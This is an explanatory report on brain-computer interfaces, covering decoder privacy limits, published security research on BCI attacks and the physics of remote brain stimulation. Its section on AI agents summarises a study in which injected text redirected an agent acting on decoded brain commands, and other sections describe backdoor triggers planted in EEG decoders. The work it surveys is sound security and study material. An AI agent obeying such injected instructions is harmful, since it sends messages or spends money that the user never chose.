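Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down, could play an on-screen piano by imagining pressing the keys. One of her implants was in the posterior parietal cortex, the region that the ultrasound team had studied in monkeys. Smith felt as if the keys were pressing themselves. Richard Andersen, who led the trial, told Scientific American that the system could detect her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted it.

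She had trained the system on this task and wanted the notes to sound, so it did not uncover a secret wish. Still, her experience weakens the idea that users can protect their privacy by deciding what to send. According to similar unpublished results from Synchron, its implant can detect a sign that a user is about to select the wrong option, slightly before the user notices. The company could use that signal to correct the mistake before the user had decided to.

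A device that measured blood flow could not anticipate its user in this way, because its delay of seconds would be much longer than the head start of a few hundred milliseconds. The delay matters much less to someone analysing a recording later.

### How much information gets through

Researchers often compare BCIs by the amount of information each choice carries. The usual formula is

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

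where B is the number of bits per trial, N is the number of options and P is the accuracy. The first term is what a perfect choice would carry, and the other two subtract the cost of errors. With two options and 80% accuracy, this gives 1 − 0.26 − 0.46, or about 0.28 bits. A perfect yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so being right four times out of five delivers little more than a quarter of it. For the four body parts in the human ultrasound study, the sum is 2 − 0.07 − 0.30, or about 1.63 bits.

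| Experiment | Options | Accuracy | Chance | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griggs and colleagues: planned eye movements, better monkey | 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.28 |
| Griggs and colleagues: planned eye movements, one session | 8 | 45% | 12.5% | 0.46 |
| Lin and colleagues: finger movements | 5 | 78% | 20% | 1.12 |
| Lin and colleagues: body parts | 4 | 95% | 25% | 1.63 |
| Kunz and colleagues: imagined words, one participant | 7 | 73% | 14.3% | 1.25 |

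The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. In the eight-target task, errors clustered near the correct target, so 0.46 bits is probably a slight underestimate.

Ultrasound was slow, even though it seems to beat the implant on these figures. Each trial with the body parts lasted about 41 seconds, including rest, which works out at 2.4 bits a minute. At that rate, a letter picked at random from the alphabet, which carries 4.7 bits, would take nearly two minutes to send. Without the rest periods, the rate would still be only about six bits a minute. The researchers designed the trials for mapping the brain, not for speed, so a system built for communication could be faster, but it would need to be very much faster before anyone could hold a conversation with ChatGPT through it.

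A low rate protects privacy much less than it might seem. Whether someone has depression is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit. A headset worn all day would also have many chances to find that answer. If a reading is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority result of five readings is right 94% of the time. Real errors are rarely independent, since a decoder that misreads a person once may well misread them the same way again. Even so, a device far too slow for typing could still be fast enough to build a profile of its wearer.

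### What users never meant to share

In the ultrasound decoding experiments, the monkeys looked at known targets and the man moved the finger named on a screen, so the researchers could label every recording with the correct answer. Inferring a mood or preference also requires labels, but a company could get them without the user's cooperation, from questionnaires that other people had filled in or from what the user typed or clicked a moment later. A BCI connected to a chatbot would steadily produce such labels.

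Some brain responses occur without a person's cooperation. *Functional Ultrasound Imaging of Auditory Responses in Comatose Patients* reports brain responses to sound in three comatose people who had had part of their skull removed. The scans did not show what the sound meant to them, but they are the clearest evidence that functional ultrasound can detect a response a person has not chosen to give.

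Mood is a plausible next target. Lin and colleagues write that the method is best suited to "slow-moving cognitive states, such as mood and movement intention", because blood flow changes quickly enough to track them. Forest Neurotech, where Norman and Aflalo worked before Merge Labs, focused largely on mental health disorders, according to Core Memory. There is a strong medical case for tracking depression, but insurers and advertisers would also be interested in the same measurement.

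So far this is a research direction and not a demonstrated ability. None of the ultrasound experiments above inferred anyone's mood, illness or political views. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California who works on tracking psychiatric symptoms, told Scientific American that she does not yet know whether recordings from many brain regions would reveal those symptoms or whether she would need to record from particular spots. EEG headsets already give users scores for alertness, focus and anxiety, which are much cruder than a diagnosis.

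Decoders currently have to be trained on each person, which gives users some protection, but this may not last. Shanechi is building models from thousands of hours of recordings of many people, in the hope that they will work on someone new, and OpenAI's planned foundation models for Merge Labs could serve the same purpose. There is reason to doubt that such models will work on new people, because in the human ultrasound results the finger decoder lost almost half its accuracy from one day to another in the same brain. Accuracy in telling body parts apart fell much less, though, and a general state such as drowsiness may be more like that broad distinction than like the movement of a single finger.

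No experiment described here has transcribed whatever a person happens to be thinking. The closest attempt used electrodes in the brain, willing participants and a decoder trained that same day, and it produced mostly gibberish. The Texas Orator's prediction of a device "capable of reading thoughts" therefore goes well beyond the evidence, especially for a sensor that measures blood. However, the counting and arrow experiments showed under laboratory conditions that an implanted BCI can pick up mental activity its user did not mean to share.

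Even people who build these systems disagree about how far that could go. Tom Oxley, Synchron's chief executive, expects that combining BCI recordings with other digital data will reveal more and more about people's inner lives. Shanechi is sceptical. She told Scientific American that "it's not magic" and that decoders depend on training data that is hard to obtain. She is right about the present, but the data is scarce partly because so few people have BCIs. A company that sold headsets to millions of people would collect more brain data than any laboratory has.

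## What security tests show about hacking brain interfaces

A large store of brain recordings would attract thieves as well as advertisers. Besides stealing data, an attacker could forge it, so that a BCI does something its user never intended, or block it, so that a person who depends on the device can't use it. Security researchers have done all three in tests, mostly on EEG systems because the headsets are cheap and easy to buy. Some of the weaknesses they found are specific to EEG, but many would affect any brain device that connects to a phone.

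### From the sensor to the feedback

A typical consumer BCI sends the sensor's recording to a phone app over a wireless link, usually Bluetooth, and the app may pass it on to the company's servers. The decoder runs on the phone or the servers, and the user receives its output as feedback, such as a cursor movement, a spoken word or, in a read-write device, stimulation.

| Point on the path | What an attacker could steal | What an attacker could forge | What an attacker could block |
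|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Recordings stored on the device | Brain activity that never happened | A clear signal, by adding noise |
| Wireless link | Recordings on their way to the phone | Commands, by replaying or inventing signals | The connection |
| Phone and app | Recordings and account details | Settings and software updates | The device's controls |
| Cloud servers | Many users' recordings at once | Stored records and messages to devices | Access to data, for a ransom |
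| AI decoder | The model, and traces of the people it learned from | A chosen wrong answer | Accuracy |
| Feedback | What the user is writing or doing | Words, movements or stimulation | The user's ability to speak or act |

In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) sort the threats to an implanted BCI by how close the attacker has to be. Some attacks require handling the device or having access to a paired phone, while others work from the same local network or from anywhere. They expect most patients to face opportunists with little skill, and prominent people to face more targeted attacks. They worry less about physical tampering because the device is inside someone's head, a protection that a headset left on a desk would not have.

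Schroder and colleagues also imagine a breach of a standard BCI used by millions of people, in which hostile actors "harvest sensitive thoughts and memories across an entire population". They are right that a flaw in one popular product would affect all its users at once. But no decoder can yet extract memories this way, so a thief would get recordings of much more limited use.

Those recordings could reveal more as decoders improve. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) warn in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* that someone could collect neural data now and wait for better decoders. They cite a study that decoded more than fifty kinds of mental process from fMRI maps that other researchers had archived for unrelated purposes. A company deciding how long to keep recordings would have to consider what decoders might do by the end of that period, which is very hard to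 predict. The simplest protection is to delete the recordings early.

### What an ordinary app could learn

*On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known experiment on stealing information through a consumer BCI. In 2012, headset makers already ran app stores, and any app could read the raw EEG signal and choose what to show on the screen. The experiment tested what a dishonest app developer could learn with those ordinary permissions, without breaking into anything.

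In one test of an attack, 28 computer science students wore an Emotiv EPOC, a 14-electrode gaming headset that cost a few hundred dollars. The attack relied on the P300, a change in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something relevant or familiar. The students watched a rapid series of images, such as digits, months, faces or maps, and a classifier ranked the images by how strongly the brain seemed to respond. Each experiment lasted about 90 seconds.

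The classifier's first guess was right about 20% of the time for the first digit of a PIN (10% by chance), almost 60% for the month of birth (about 8% by chance), and 30% for the area where a student lived. When Martinovic and colleagues tried to identify the students' banks by showing them ten logos, the attack failed because the students recognised every logo. Pictures of cash machines and debit cards worked better.

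The researchers also measured how much the attack reduced an attacker's uncertainty:

r = 100 × (1 − H / log₂ K)

Here K is the number of possible answers, H is the uncertainty left after the attack, in bits, and r is the percentage reduction in uncertainty. The best classifier reduced uncertainty by roughly 15% to 40%. With twelve months to choose from, the uncertainty starts at log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. The attack removed about 43% of it, leaving 2.04 bits, as if the attacker were choosing among about four equally likely months. A 15% reduction for a single digit would still leave the equivalent of seven equally likely digits out of ten.

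These results show that brain signals do leak private information, but the experimental conditions made the attack easier. The students had memorised a random PIN for the experiment and knew they would have to enter its first digit afterwards. An on-screen message asked for their month of birth just before the months appeared, and in the map experiment they counted how often their own area lit up. The sample was also small, so a 20% success rate among 28 people means five or six correct guesses, compared with about three by luck alone.

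Most of the tests used a classifier trained while the students deliberately counted digits, but Martinovic and colleagues also trained one by showing them Barack Obama's face among strangers' faces. The students did not have to cooperate in this training because the researchers could assume that everyone would recognise him. This version revealed less information, but an app could disguise such a test as part of a game.

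In *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain*, Lange, Massart and colleagues later confirmed that an attacker can probably recover part of a PIN, but found that recovering all of it remains difficult. Health information may be a more worrying target because a person can't change a diagnosis the way they can change a PIN. In *Disease Detector*, Mandal and Saxena (2025) studied how an attacker might infer disease from a consumer headset's signals, using brain activity associated with different body postures.

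### Forging a brain signal

An attacker can control a BCI by making the computer register a particular signal as if the brain had produced it, without having to control the brain itself.

Attackers can falsify brain signals at the sensor. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma used radio waves to inject false brainwaves into EEG equipment from a distance. Earlier attacks needed access to at least the EEG data stream, which made them hard to carry out in real settings. Hossen, Tu and Hei also injected physical signals into EEG systems and studied how much this degraded the machine-learning models that interpret the readings. Both attacks made the equipment record false data, so encrypting the data on its way to the decoder would not have stopped them.

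Many of the weaknesses further along the path are ordinary software flaws. In *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Tarkhani, Qendro and colleagues (2022) tested devices from Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI and found more than 300 vulnerabilities across six major routes of attack. These could expose users' recordings or, at worst, let a remote attacker take control of a device that the BCI operated. The number is a sign of poor security, but it does not measure the danger to a particular user, because one missing password check can matter more than many flaws that attackers cannot reach.

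Some of the same researchers went further in the NERVE preprint of September 2026. Madhavapeddy, one of its co-authors, describes five classes of attack, whose initials spell the name:

- Neuro-mimetic forgery creates an artificial signal that looks like real brain activity, without using any data from the victim.
- Evasion via desynchronisation shifts a signal by a fraction of a second, so the decoder misses the part it needs.
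- Replay-based hijacking records a real brain signal and sends it again later to repeat a command.
- Vein tapping exploits unencrypted radio links, missing authentication, exposed model files and unsafe software.
- Embedded backdoors are hidden instructions in a decoder that make it misbehave when a particular trigger appears.

The team built a testing framework called EEGle and used it to find 17 new attacks specific to brain devices. They also attacked a BCI game from Cybathlon 2024, a competition for people who use assistive technology. The game has three tasks: controlling a cursor, navigating a wheelchair and operating an ice machine with a robotic arm. According to Madhavapeddy, the researchers hijacked all three in about eight seconds, using replayed and artificial signals. In the ice machine task, a wrong reading tipped the arm over.

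The eight-second figure measures only speed, and Madhavapeddy's summary does not include success rates for individual devices. A game is also a safer and more predictable target than a person in a real wheelchair. Even so, the demonstration went from a forged signal all the way to a completed action, whereas many earlier studies stopped once the decoder had produced a wrong output.

Madhavapeddy adds that large language models can now supply the physiological details needed for a convincing forgery, so an attacker no longer has to know any neuroscience. Attackers and manufacturers can both use these models to search a device's software for flaws, but a manufacturer has to repair the flaws in every device it has sold, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw.

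### What AI decoders add to the risk

Someone who can alter a decoder's training examples can alter what it learns. *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that adding recordings with a particular pulse to the training data could create a backdoor. The decoder then assigned any new recording containing that pulse to the answer the attacker had chosen. The NERVE team disguised their triggers as an eye blink, a muscle twitch or interference from mains electricity. These disturbances are so common in EEG that an engineer reviewing the recordings could easily ignore them.

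A company that trains on data from millions of customers, or on data it buys, cannot inspect every recording by hand. Ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal a backdoor either, because the decoder works normally until the trigger appears.

Foundation models create another shared weakness. A developer can build a decoder for a particular task by adapting a large, public EEG model with a small amount of private data. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) tested whether keeping that decoder secret protects it. They assumed an attacker has the public model and a few labelled recordings from the same kind of task, but has never seen or used the private decoder. Across three EEG tasks and four public models, small changes to the EEG signals, calculated from the public model, could mislead the private decoders built on it.

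Cong and colleagues worked entirely with digital recordings. Their attack requires the ability to change a recording before it reaches the decoder, so encryption and authentication on the wireless link would block one obvious way to do this. The study is still relevant to Merge Labs because OpenAI has promised to help it develop foundation models. If the companies released such a model for others to build on, one weakness could spread to many products. Keeping the model private would make this attack harder but would also prevent outside researchers from examining it for flaws.

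A trained model can also reveal information about the people in its training data. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways this can happen. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. If everyone in that set had epilepsy, learning that someone was in it would reveal their diagnosis. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's behaviour to estimate features of the original data. Deleting a user's recordings might therefore leave traces of them in a company's systems. Much of the evidence comes from machine learning in general, and it is less clear how much a commercial brain decoder would leak.

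### When the command goes to an AI agent

Altman wants to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond. That would add a step, because the decoded thought would become an instruction to another AI system. If that system can send messages or spend money, a false reading could cause an unintended message or purchase, rather than just an unintended cursor movement.

Tai (2026), in *Brain-Prompt Injection*, tested this arrangement with 5,400 EEG recordings of people moving their left or right fist, or imagining it. The decoded commands went to harmless imitations of software tools. In some tests, misleading text from another source changed what the AI agent did even though the brain signal was genuine, so a security monitor that checked only the EEG could not detect the attack. Tracking where each instruction came from blocked all of these attacks in Tai's tests.

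One carefully altered recording can cause two different decoders to make the same mistake, because both read the same signal. Requiring them to agree before the device acts may therefore not stop an attack. Even if they usually agree on unaltered recordings, that does not show how often they would make the same mistake under attack.

Tai found that asking for a separate confirmation signal worked better but blocked most genuine commands. At the strictest setting, the system accepted none of the forged commands but carried out only 15% of the genuine ones. A looser setting carried out about 45% of the genuine commands and accepted about 12% of the forgeries. When the attacker could also alter the confirmation signal, almost every forgery succeeded.

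For a healthy user, tapping a phone would probably confirm a payment better than a second brain signal. Someone who cannot move or speak may not have that choice, and Merge Labs plans to start with patients.

### Defences and what they cost

Schroder and colleagues make separate recommendations for manufacturers and regulators, and most of them are familiar from other connected devices. Implants should be able to receive software updates without surgery, and the system should check each update at download, transfer and installation. If an update fails, the device should return to a stable version. Implants may stay in the body for 12 to 15 years, so a manufacturer would have to keep paying for this work long after the sale. Bagley and colleagues add that a device should refuse any update without a valid digital signature from a verified party. This blocks updates from outsiders, but a dishonest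 employee who can sign updates could still send a harmful one.

Users and doctors should also have to prove who they are before seeing data or changing settings. Schroder and colleagues recommend separate logins for reading and editing, so that someone who only needs to view a recording cannot change how the device works. The user should be able to reset or block a login. The main drawback is inconvenience, but a complicated login could be dangerous if a doctor needed to change a stimulation setting in an emergency.

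The advice to limit connectivity is harder to apply to Merge Labs. An implant that controls seizures may need a connection only to transfer data or change settings occasionally, so its user can switch off the wireless link the rest of the time. An interface for talking to ChatGPT would need a connection whenever it was in use. Decoding brain signals on the device would reduce how much raw data leaves it, but would require more computing power close to the head.

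Encryption also uses power, and an implant must not heat the surrounding tissue. Schroder and colleagues reproduce a 2020 survey that compared a research design called HALO with seven other devices, including Neuralink's, and none of the seven encrypted its data. HALO included encryption within a safety limit of 15 milliwatts, so the power limit doesn't justify leaving it out. The survey is weak evidence about the devices companies sell now, because it is old and several of the seven seem to be academic designs, although Schroder and colleagues call them products on the market.

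Schroder and colleagues would save power by requiring encryption only for data in transit and making it optional for data stored on an implant with no physical ports. That would be a poor rule for a headset, which someone could lose.

They also recommend training decoders on deliberately misleading signals so that the decoders learn to resist them. Another suggestion is to monitor the user's cognitive status and refer decisions back to the user when the system detects a suspicious input. They do not estimate how much these measures would reduce accuracy or how much time they would take. Monitoring cognitive status would also create more sensitive data to protect.

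Tarkhani and colleagues tested a different defence, called Argus, which tracks sensitive data through the software and blocks forbidden transfers. It added less than 15% to memory use and processing, a modest increase for a device with power to spare. But Madhavapeddy, who worked on Argus, acknowledges that it covers only the software half of the problem. He knows of no published protection against some of the signal attacks, including those that shift the timing.

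Ransomware locks data or a whole system until the victim pays. Bagley and colleagues report more than 4,700 confirmed attacks across all industries between January and September 2025. Someone like Casey Harrell could lose his main way of speaking if ransomware locked his BCI. Bagley and colleagues say the most effective defence is to let only approved programs run. This would make it harder to offer an open app store, which a consumer company might want for commercial reasons.

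These measures mainly keep intruders out. Sun and colleagues grade methods from PS1, the weakest, to PS4 by how well they prevent someone from linking data or a trained model back to a person.

| Level | Typical methods | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| PS1 | Access controls, local storage, collecting less data | Anyone who gets past the controls may be able to read the data |
| PS2 | Federated learning, which trains a model where the data is and shares only the model updates | The updates can still reveal information about individuals |
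| PS3 | Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to limit what a model reveals about any one person | Lower accuracy and less stable training |
| PS4 | Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with data it cannot read | Heavy use of computing power and memory, and longer delays |

The trade-offs are especially difficult for BCIs. Brain signals are already noisy and vary greatly between people, so the extra noise from differential privacy can easily hide the information a decoder needs. Homomorphic encryption protects much better against a server breach or snooping by a company, but Sun and colleagues consider it far from ready for large-scale, real-time control. The delay it adds could make a cursor unusable, though it would hardly matter for an overnight sleep report.

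A less demanding approach is to alter the recordings before sharing them. In one experiment that Sun and colleagues describe, small changes to EEG data reduced the average accuracy of classifiers from 62.25% to 35.70% when they inferred identity, gender and experience with BCIs. The decoder's accuracy at its main task hardly changed. However, the protection may weaken against a different kind of classifier, and mood or intention would be harder to hide than a fixed label such as gender.

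A company could encrypt every brain signal perfectly and still expose private information through the system's output, for example by giving an app a running estimate of the user's mood. The grade for the whole system depends on its weakest part, so a claim of strong encryption would answer only part of the privacy question.

### Which results apply to ultrasound

Sun and colleagues caution against assuming that EEG results always apply to other sensors, and none of the attack experiments above used functional ultrasound. Attacks closer to the sensor are less likely to work unchanged on a different type of sensor.

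The 2012 experiment showed images in quick succession and looked for a response within a fraction of a second. In the human ultrasound study by Lin and colleagues, the blood signal peaked six to nine seconds after the instruction to move. At about two images a second, the responses to a dozen or more images would overlap. An attacker could show the images more slowly, but the test would take longer and the user would have more chance to notice it.

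Shifting a signal by a fraction of a second should also be less disruptive to a decoder that uses slow changes in blood flow. If Merge Labs develops fast molecular reporters, timing attacks could become practical again.

Radio interference is harder to assess. An attacker would have to imitate the echoes that an ultrasound probe picks up or disrupt the electronics that process them, and the EEG experiments do not show how difficult either would be.

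Attacks on the rest of the path should carry over almost completely. A missing password or a badly protected server is just as dangerous whether the recordings contain voltages or images of blood flow. Backdoors and leaks from training data are machine learning problems, so they could affect an ultrasound decoder too, although a backdoor would probably have a different trigger, perhaps the blur from a head movement instead of an eye blink.

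Replay could be even easier with ultrasound. The monkey decoder built by Griggs and colleagues could still use recordings 42 days old. If human recordings prove equally stable, a stolen one might still pass as genuine weeks later. A system could prevent this by giving each transmission a code that works only once, but designers would have to include this protection from the start.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

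The closest real case involved a sleep mask with EEG sensors and electrical stimulation for the muscles around the eyes. The AI engineer Aimilios Hatzistamou had bought the mask through Kickstarter from a small Chinese company. It kept disconnecting from its app, so he asked Anthropic's Claude to work out how it communicated and build a replacement control panel. He found that he could also see other customers' EEG recordings and trigger the electrical stimulation in their masks while they slept. He described this in February 2026 in *My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker*. An MQTT broker is a server that passes messages between connected devices.

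Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other people's brainwaves* attributed the access to poor software with high-level credentials built into it. Hatzistamou was trying to repair his own mask, not attack anyone, and the impulses would have gone to people's facial muscles rather than their brains. But the recordings belonged to real customers, and he reached them without specialist knowledge of neuroscience.

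A similar mistake appeared in a device that does stimulate the brain. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18164* (2026), a vulnerability notice published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute on 13 August 2026, describes an undocumented credential shared by every unit of the device. Anyone within Bluetooth range could use it to change the stimulation settings. The flaw scored 8.1 out of 10 for severity on an older scale and 7.2 on a newer one. The potential harm would depend on the limits built into the hardware, and the notice does not report any exploitation.

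As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a malicious attack on a BCI user outside research. This is only limited reassurance, because few people use BCIs and their recordings have so far been much less obviously profitable to criminals than bank details. Some attacks could also have gone unnoticed, since a company may be unable to tell an intruder from a customer when every device accepts the same password.

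## What stimulation studies and physics say about remote access to the brain

The owners of the hackable sleep masks chose to put them on, a step that warnings about "remote access to the brain" often leave out. The phrase can mean three things. Someone might act on a person's brain from a distance when the person has no device on or in their head. Someone might take over a worn or implanted device through a network. Or the device's maker might use the access it already has for updates and remote adjustments.

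### Ultrasound through the air

Sound reflects when it passes between materials with different acoustic impedances. A material's impedance is its density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. When a wave meets the boundary head-on, the share of its energy that gets through is

T = 4Z₁Z₂ / (Z₁ + Z₂)²

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two impedances. Air has an impedance of about 400 rayl, the usual unit, and soft tissue about 1.5 million. So

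T = (4 × 400 × 1,500,000) / (1,500,400)² ≈ 0.0011

Only about 0.1% of the energy enters the tissue, and the skull then absorbs some of that. *Review of Audiovestibular Symptoms Following Exposure to Acoustic and Electromagnetic Energy* (Lubner, Kondamuri and colleagues, 2020) gives the same figure. *Coupling Agents in Acoustofluidics* states that 99.998% of the energy is reflected, but its own impedance values give 99.9%.

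*Focused ultrasound neuromodulation for psychiatric disorders* (Prasad, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 human studies of brain stimulation, and the lowest pulse intensity it lists is 3 watts per square centimetre. Because so little sound passes from air into the body, a beam sent through the air would need about 2,800 watts per square centimetre to get that much through the skin. Its pressure would have to swing one and a half atmospheres above and below normal, which no ordinary sound wave can do because air pressure cannot fall below zero.

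An emitter surrounding the head could ease this limit by spreading the sound over the scalp and letting it converge inside. The sound would still have to be extremely intense, and the victim would have to be inside a large machine.

Frequency is another obstacle. Stimulation typically uses 250 to 650 kHz, according to *Repeated Application of Transcranial Diagnostic Ultrasound Towards the Visual Cortex*. Air absorbs high frequencies strongly, so the airborne sensors in *Air-Coupled Ultrasound Systems for Biomedical Applications* mostly work between 20 and 80 kHz. At 40 kHz, the wavelength in tissue is almost 4 cm, which is far too long for the ultrasound to be focused on a small part of the brain.

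Reading a brain through the air would be harder still, because the echo has to come back out. The formula gives the same loss in both directions, so about one millionth of the energy would remain after the two crossings, even with a perfect reflector inside the head. Airborne ultrasound can monitor vital signs, but it does not need to enter the body to do so.

Gel solves the problem by removing the air. Its impedance is so close to that of tissue that, by the same formula, about 99.9% of the energy passes. *The Use of Ultrasound Imaging in Continuous Blood Vessel Area and Velocity* explains that even small air pockets under a probe can block the sound. The alternatives to gel are soft pads or a water bath. An ultrasound headset would therefore need close contact with the scalp, probably through hair, which traps air. A conscious person would be very likely to notice it.

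### What the calculation does not rule out

The ear is an exception because the middle ear evolved to carry sound from air into fluid. In *Air-conducted ultrasound below the hearing threshold elicits functional changes*, Weichenberger, Bug and colleagues (2022) played a 21.5 kHz tone into one ear of each of 15 people during a memory task. A region involved in attention was more active when the tone was just too quiet to hear than when it was audible. But neither tone produced a significant difference from silence, so this is weak evidence of any effect. The tone also reached the ear through a sealed tube rather than through open air.

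Expectation can produce symptoms too. In an earlier double-blind experiment that Weichenberger and colleagues cite, an inaudible tone did no harm, but people who wrongly believed it was playing reported slightly more ear pain, dizziness and ringing in the ears.

Radio waves avoid the boundary problem because they can create sound inside the head. A short, powerful pulse warms tissue by about a millionth of a degree, and the tissue expands, sending a pressure wave to the inner ear. Lubner and colleagues report that people hear this as a click, buzz or hiss, and that normal outdoor noise can mask it. This effect, called microwave hearing, acts on the nervous system from a distance, but it works through the ear and gives no control over what anyone thinks.

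Some American officials suspect that pulsed radio waves caused Havana syndrome, the headaches, dizziness, memory loss and other symptoms that US staff first reported in Cuba. The National Intelligence Council (2024) said that most US intelligence agencies considered it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. CBS News has since reported that the Pentagon is testing a backpack-sized radio device that investigators believe may reproduce the symptoms, but Scientific American still lists such a device among the unproven causes. The dispute is about radio weapons, so it has little bearing on an ultrasound interface.

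### What ultrasound can do with a device on the head

A person wearing a suitable device has already removed the air gap. The beam then presses on the membranes of neurons and probably opens channels that let charged particles through, although researchers disagree about the mechanism. Prasad and colleagues explain that short pulses with long gaps tend to excite neurons, while longer pulse trains tend to quieten them. The same device could therefore excite or quieten a brain region, depending on its settings.

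The review covered 14 studies with a total of 242 people, most of them with depression. These five studies show the range of results. A sham treatment is a fake one that participants cannot tell from the real one.

| Condition and participants | Target | Comparison | Effect | Duration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, 26 | Left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Sham | Average depression score fell from 28.5 to 16.8; with sham, from 29.2 to 25.7 | Still lower two weeks later | No serious events |
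| Depression or bipolar disorder, 22 | Subcallosal cingulate cortex | Sham, with each person due to receive both | Greater improvement after 24 hours among those who followed the protocol | No difference after seven days | Two severe psychiatric events |
| Treatment-resistant depression, 5 | Subcallosal cingulate cortex | None | Average depression score fell from 37.2 to 14.8 in five days | Nobody still met the standard for a response after four weeks | Sleepiness in 31 of 125 sessions |
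| Treatment-resistant anxiety, 25 | Right amygdala | None | Average anxiety score fell by 12.6 points | Measured at the end of treatment | None |
| Opioid addiction, 8 | Nucleus accumbens on both sides | None | Median craving fell by 91% | Lasted 90 days; five people were still abstinent | No serious events |

The studies without a sham group need particular caution, because people often improve when they expect a treatment to work. After the anxiety study, the same team began a randomised trial, and its interim results showed improvement in both the treated and control groups. *High-intensity focused ultrasound (HIFU) and low-intensity focused ultrasound (LIFU) as neurosurgical approaches* (Cervantes-Hernández, Montúfar Medrano and colleagues, 2026) found that side effects were generally mild, but that small samples and a risk of bias limited the evidence.

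The two severe events matter most for security. Both people became more depressed and had suicidal thoughts after real stimulation, and one intentionally overdosed. Both recovered over the next two weeks. Severe depression can worsen on its own, so two cases do not prove that ultrasound was the cause. But both events happened under medical supervision with settings chosen to help, whereas a hacker would be unsupervised and could choose harmful settings.

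Studies of healthy people are a better guide to a consumer product than studies of patients. *Using Low-Intensity Focused Ultrasound to Treat Depression and Anxiety Disorders* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which 30 seconds of ultrasound to the right prefrontal cortex improved volunteers' mood for at least half an hour. In a later study of 152 people, mood changes were unrelated to the ultrasound, but the ultrasound made participants more willing to approach and less likely to withdraw in a virtual maze. If that result is replicated, a device could alter someone's behaviour without changing their mood in a way that might alert them.

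Forest Neurotech, where two of Merge Labs' founders previously worked, entered a device in a British safety study that can both read and write brain activity, the combination that worries Merge Labs' critics. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the £6.5 million trial would involve about 30 people who were missing part of their skull after a brain injury. They would wear the device on the scalp over the gap for two hours while researchers measured brain activity and tested whether stimulation could alter mood and motivation. A trial of this size can reveal common side effects much more easily than rare ones.

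Sonogenetics could make stimulation more selective. In February 2022, Chalasani's group at the Salk Institute reported that it had extended the technique from worms to mammals. The group used ultrasound from outside the body to activate only the brain cells it had engineered to respond to sound (Mesa, *Researchers Use Ultrasound to Control Neurons in Mice*).

Neurotech Reports quotes synthetic biologist Logan Thrasher Collins as saying that genes delivered by AAV, a virus often used in gene therapy, stay active for years, so users' neurons would still respond to ultrasound after they stopped wearing their headset. A stranger would still need to get sound into a user's head, and the neurons would have to be about a thousand times more sensitive to make up for the sound lost at the skin.

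### Changing a mood and inserting a thought

All these experiments changed how active a brain region was, and sometimes how people felt or behaved, but none put a particular belief, memory or sentence into anyone's mind. A beam of ultrasound raises or lowers the activity of many neurons together, whereas a specific thought presumably depends on which of those neurons fire and when.

Implanted electrodes have delivered somewhat more specific content. Buntz (2025), in *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, describes studies in which stimulating the visual cortex traced letter shapes that blind people could recognise. Stimulation can therefore convey simple information, beyond the formless spots that Kozai described. In other research, stimulating the hippocampus, a region important for memory, improved recall on particular tasks by about 37% in people with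 epilepsy. It helped them remember what they had just seen but did not give them new memories.

Ultrasound can also influence decisions. *Transcranial focused ultrasound to V5 enhances human visual motion brain-computer interface* cites an experiment that biased monkeys' choices by stimulating a region that helps control eye movements. The study itself used ultrasound to sharpen people's attention to movement, which made them better at using an EEG-based BCI. Both effects are subtle, but an advertiser might only need to push someone slightly towards one of two options, rather than insert a thought.

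Mood and thought are not entirely separate either. In 1999, Bejjani and colleagues described a woman with Parkinson's disease who became intensely sad within seconds after her doctors switched on one of her electrodes. She spoke of feeling useless and no longer wanting to live. The feelings disappeared within 90 seconds after they switched it off. The electrode caused a mood that brought those ideas to mind, rather than supplying the ideas itself.

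### Hijacking a stimulator

That patient was receiving deep brain stimulation, in which a generator, usually implanted in the chest, sends pulses to electrodes in the brain. Doctors adjust the generator wirelessly, which makes these implants the closest precedent for a read-write BCI that could be hacked.

In *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (2018), Marin and colleagues worked out how a widely used commercial neurostimulator communicated with its external programmer, using inexpensive radio equipment and no inside information. The messages were neither encrypted nor authenticated, and the team carried out several attacks by radio in a laboratory, not on a patient. The shared Bluetooth password that INCIBE reported in 2026 suggests that some manufacturers still make similar mistakes.

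*Brainjacking* (2016), by Pycroft and colleagues, describes more speculative harms. An attacker who knew nothing about the patient could switch off the stimulation, drain the battery or damage tissue. An attacker who knew the patient's condition and where the electrodes were might cause pain, weaken impulse control or alter emotions. Pycroft and colleagues based these possibilities on the known effects of stimulation, such as the sudden sadness in the 1999 case, but did not show that anyone could reliably produce those effects in a chosen victim.

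Implanted electrodes stay where the surgeon put them, but an array of ultrasound transducers can move its focus by changing the timing of its pulses. An attacker who hijacked an ultrasound device might therefore reach parts of the brain that the owner never agreed to stimulate. Aiming accurately would require a map of the person's head and skull, but the device might have one stored.

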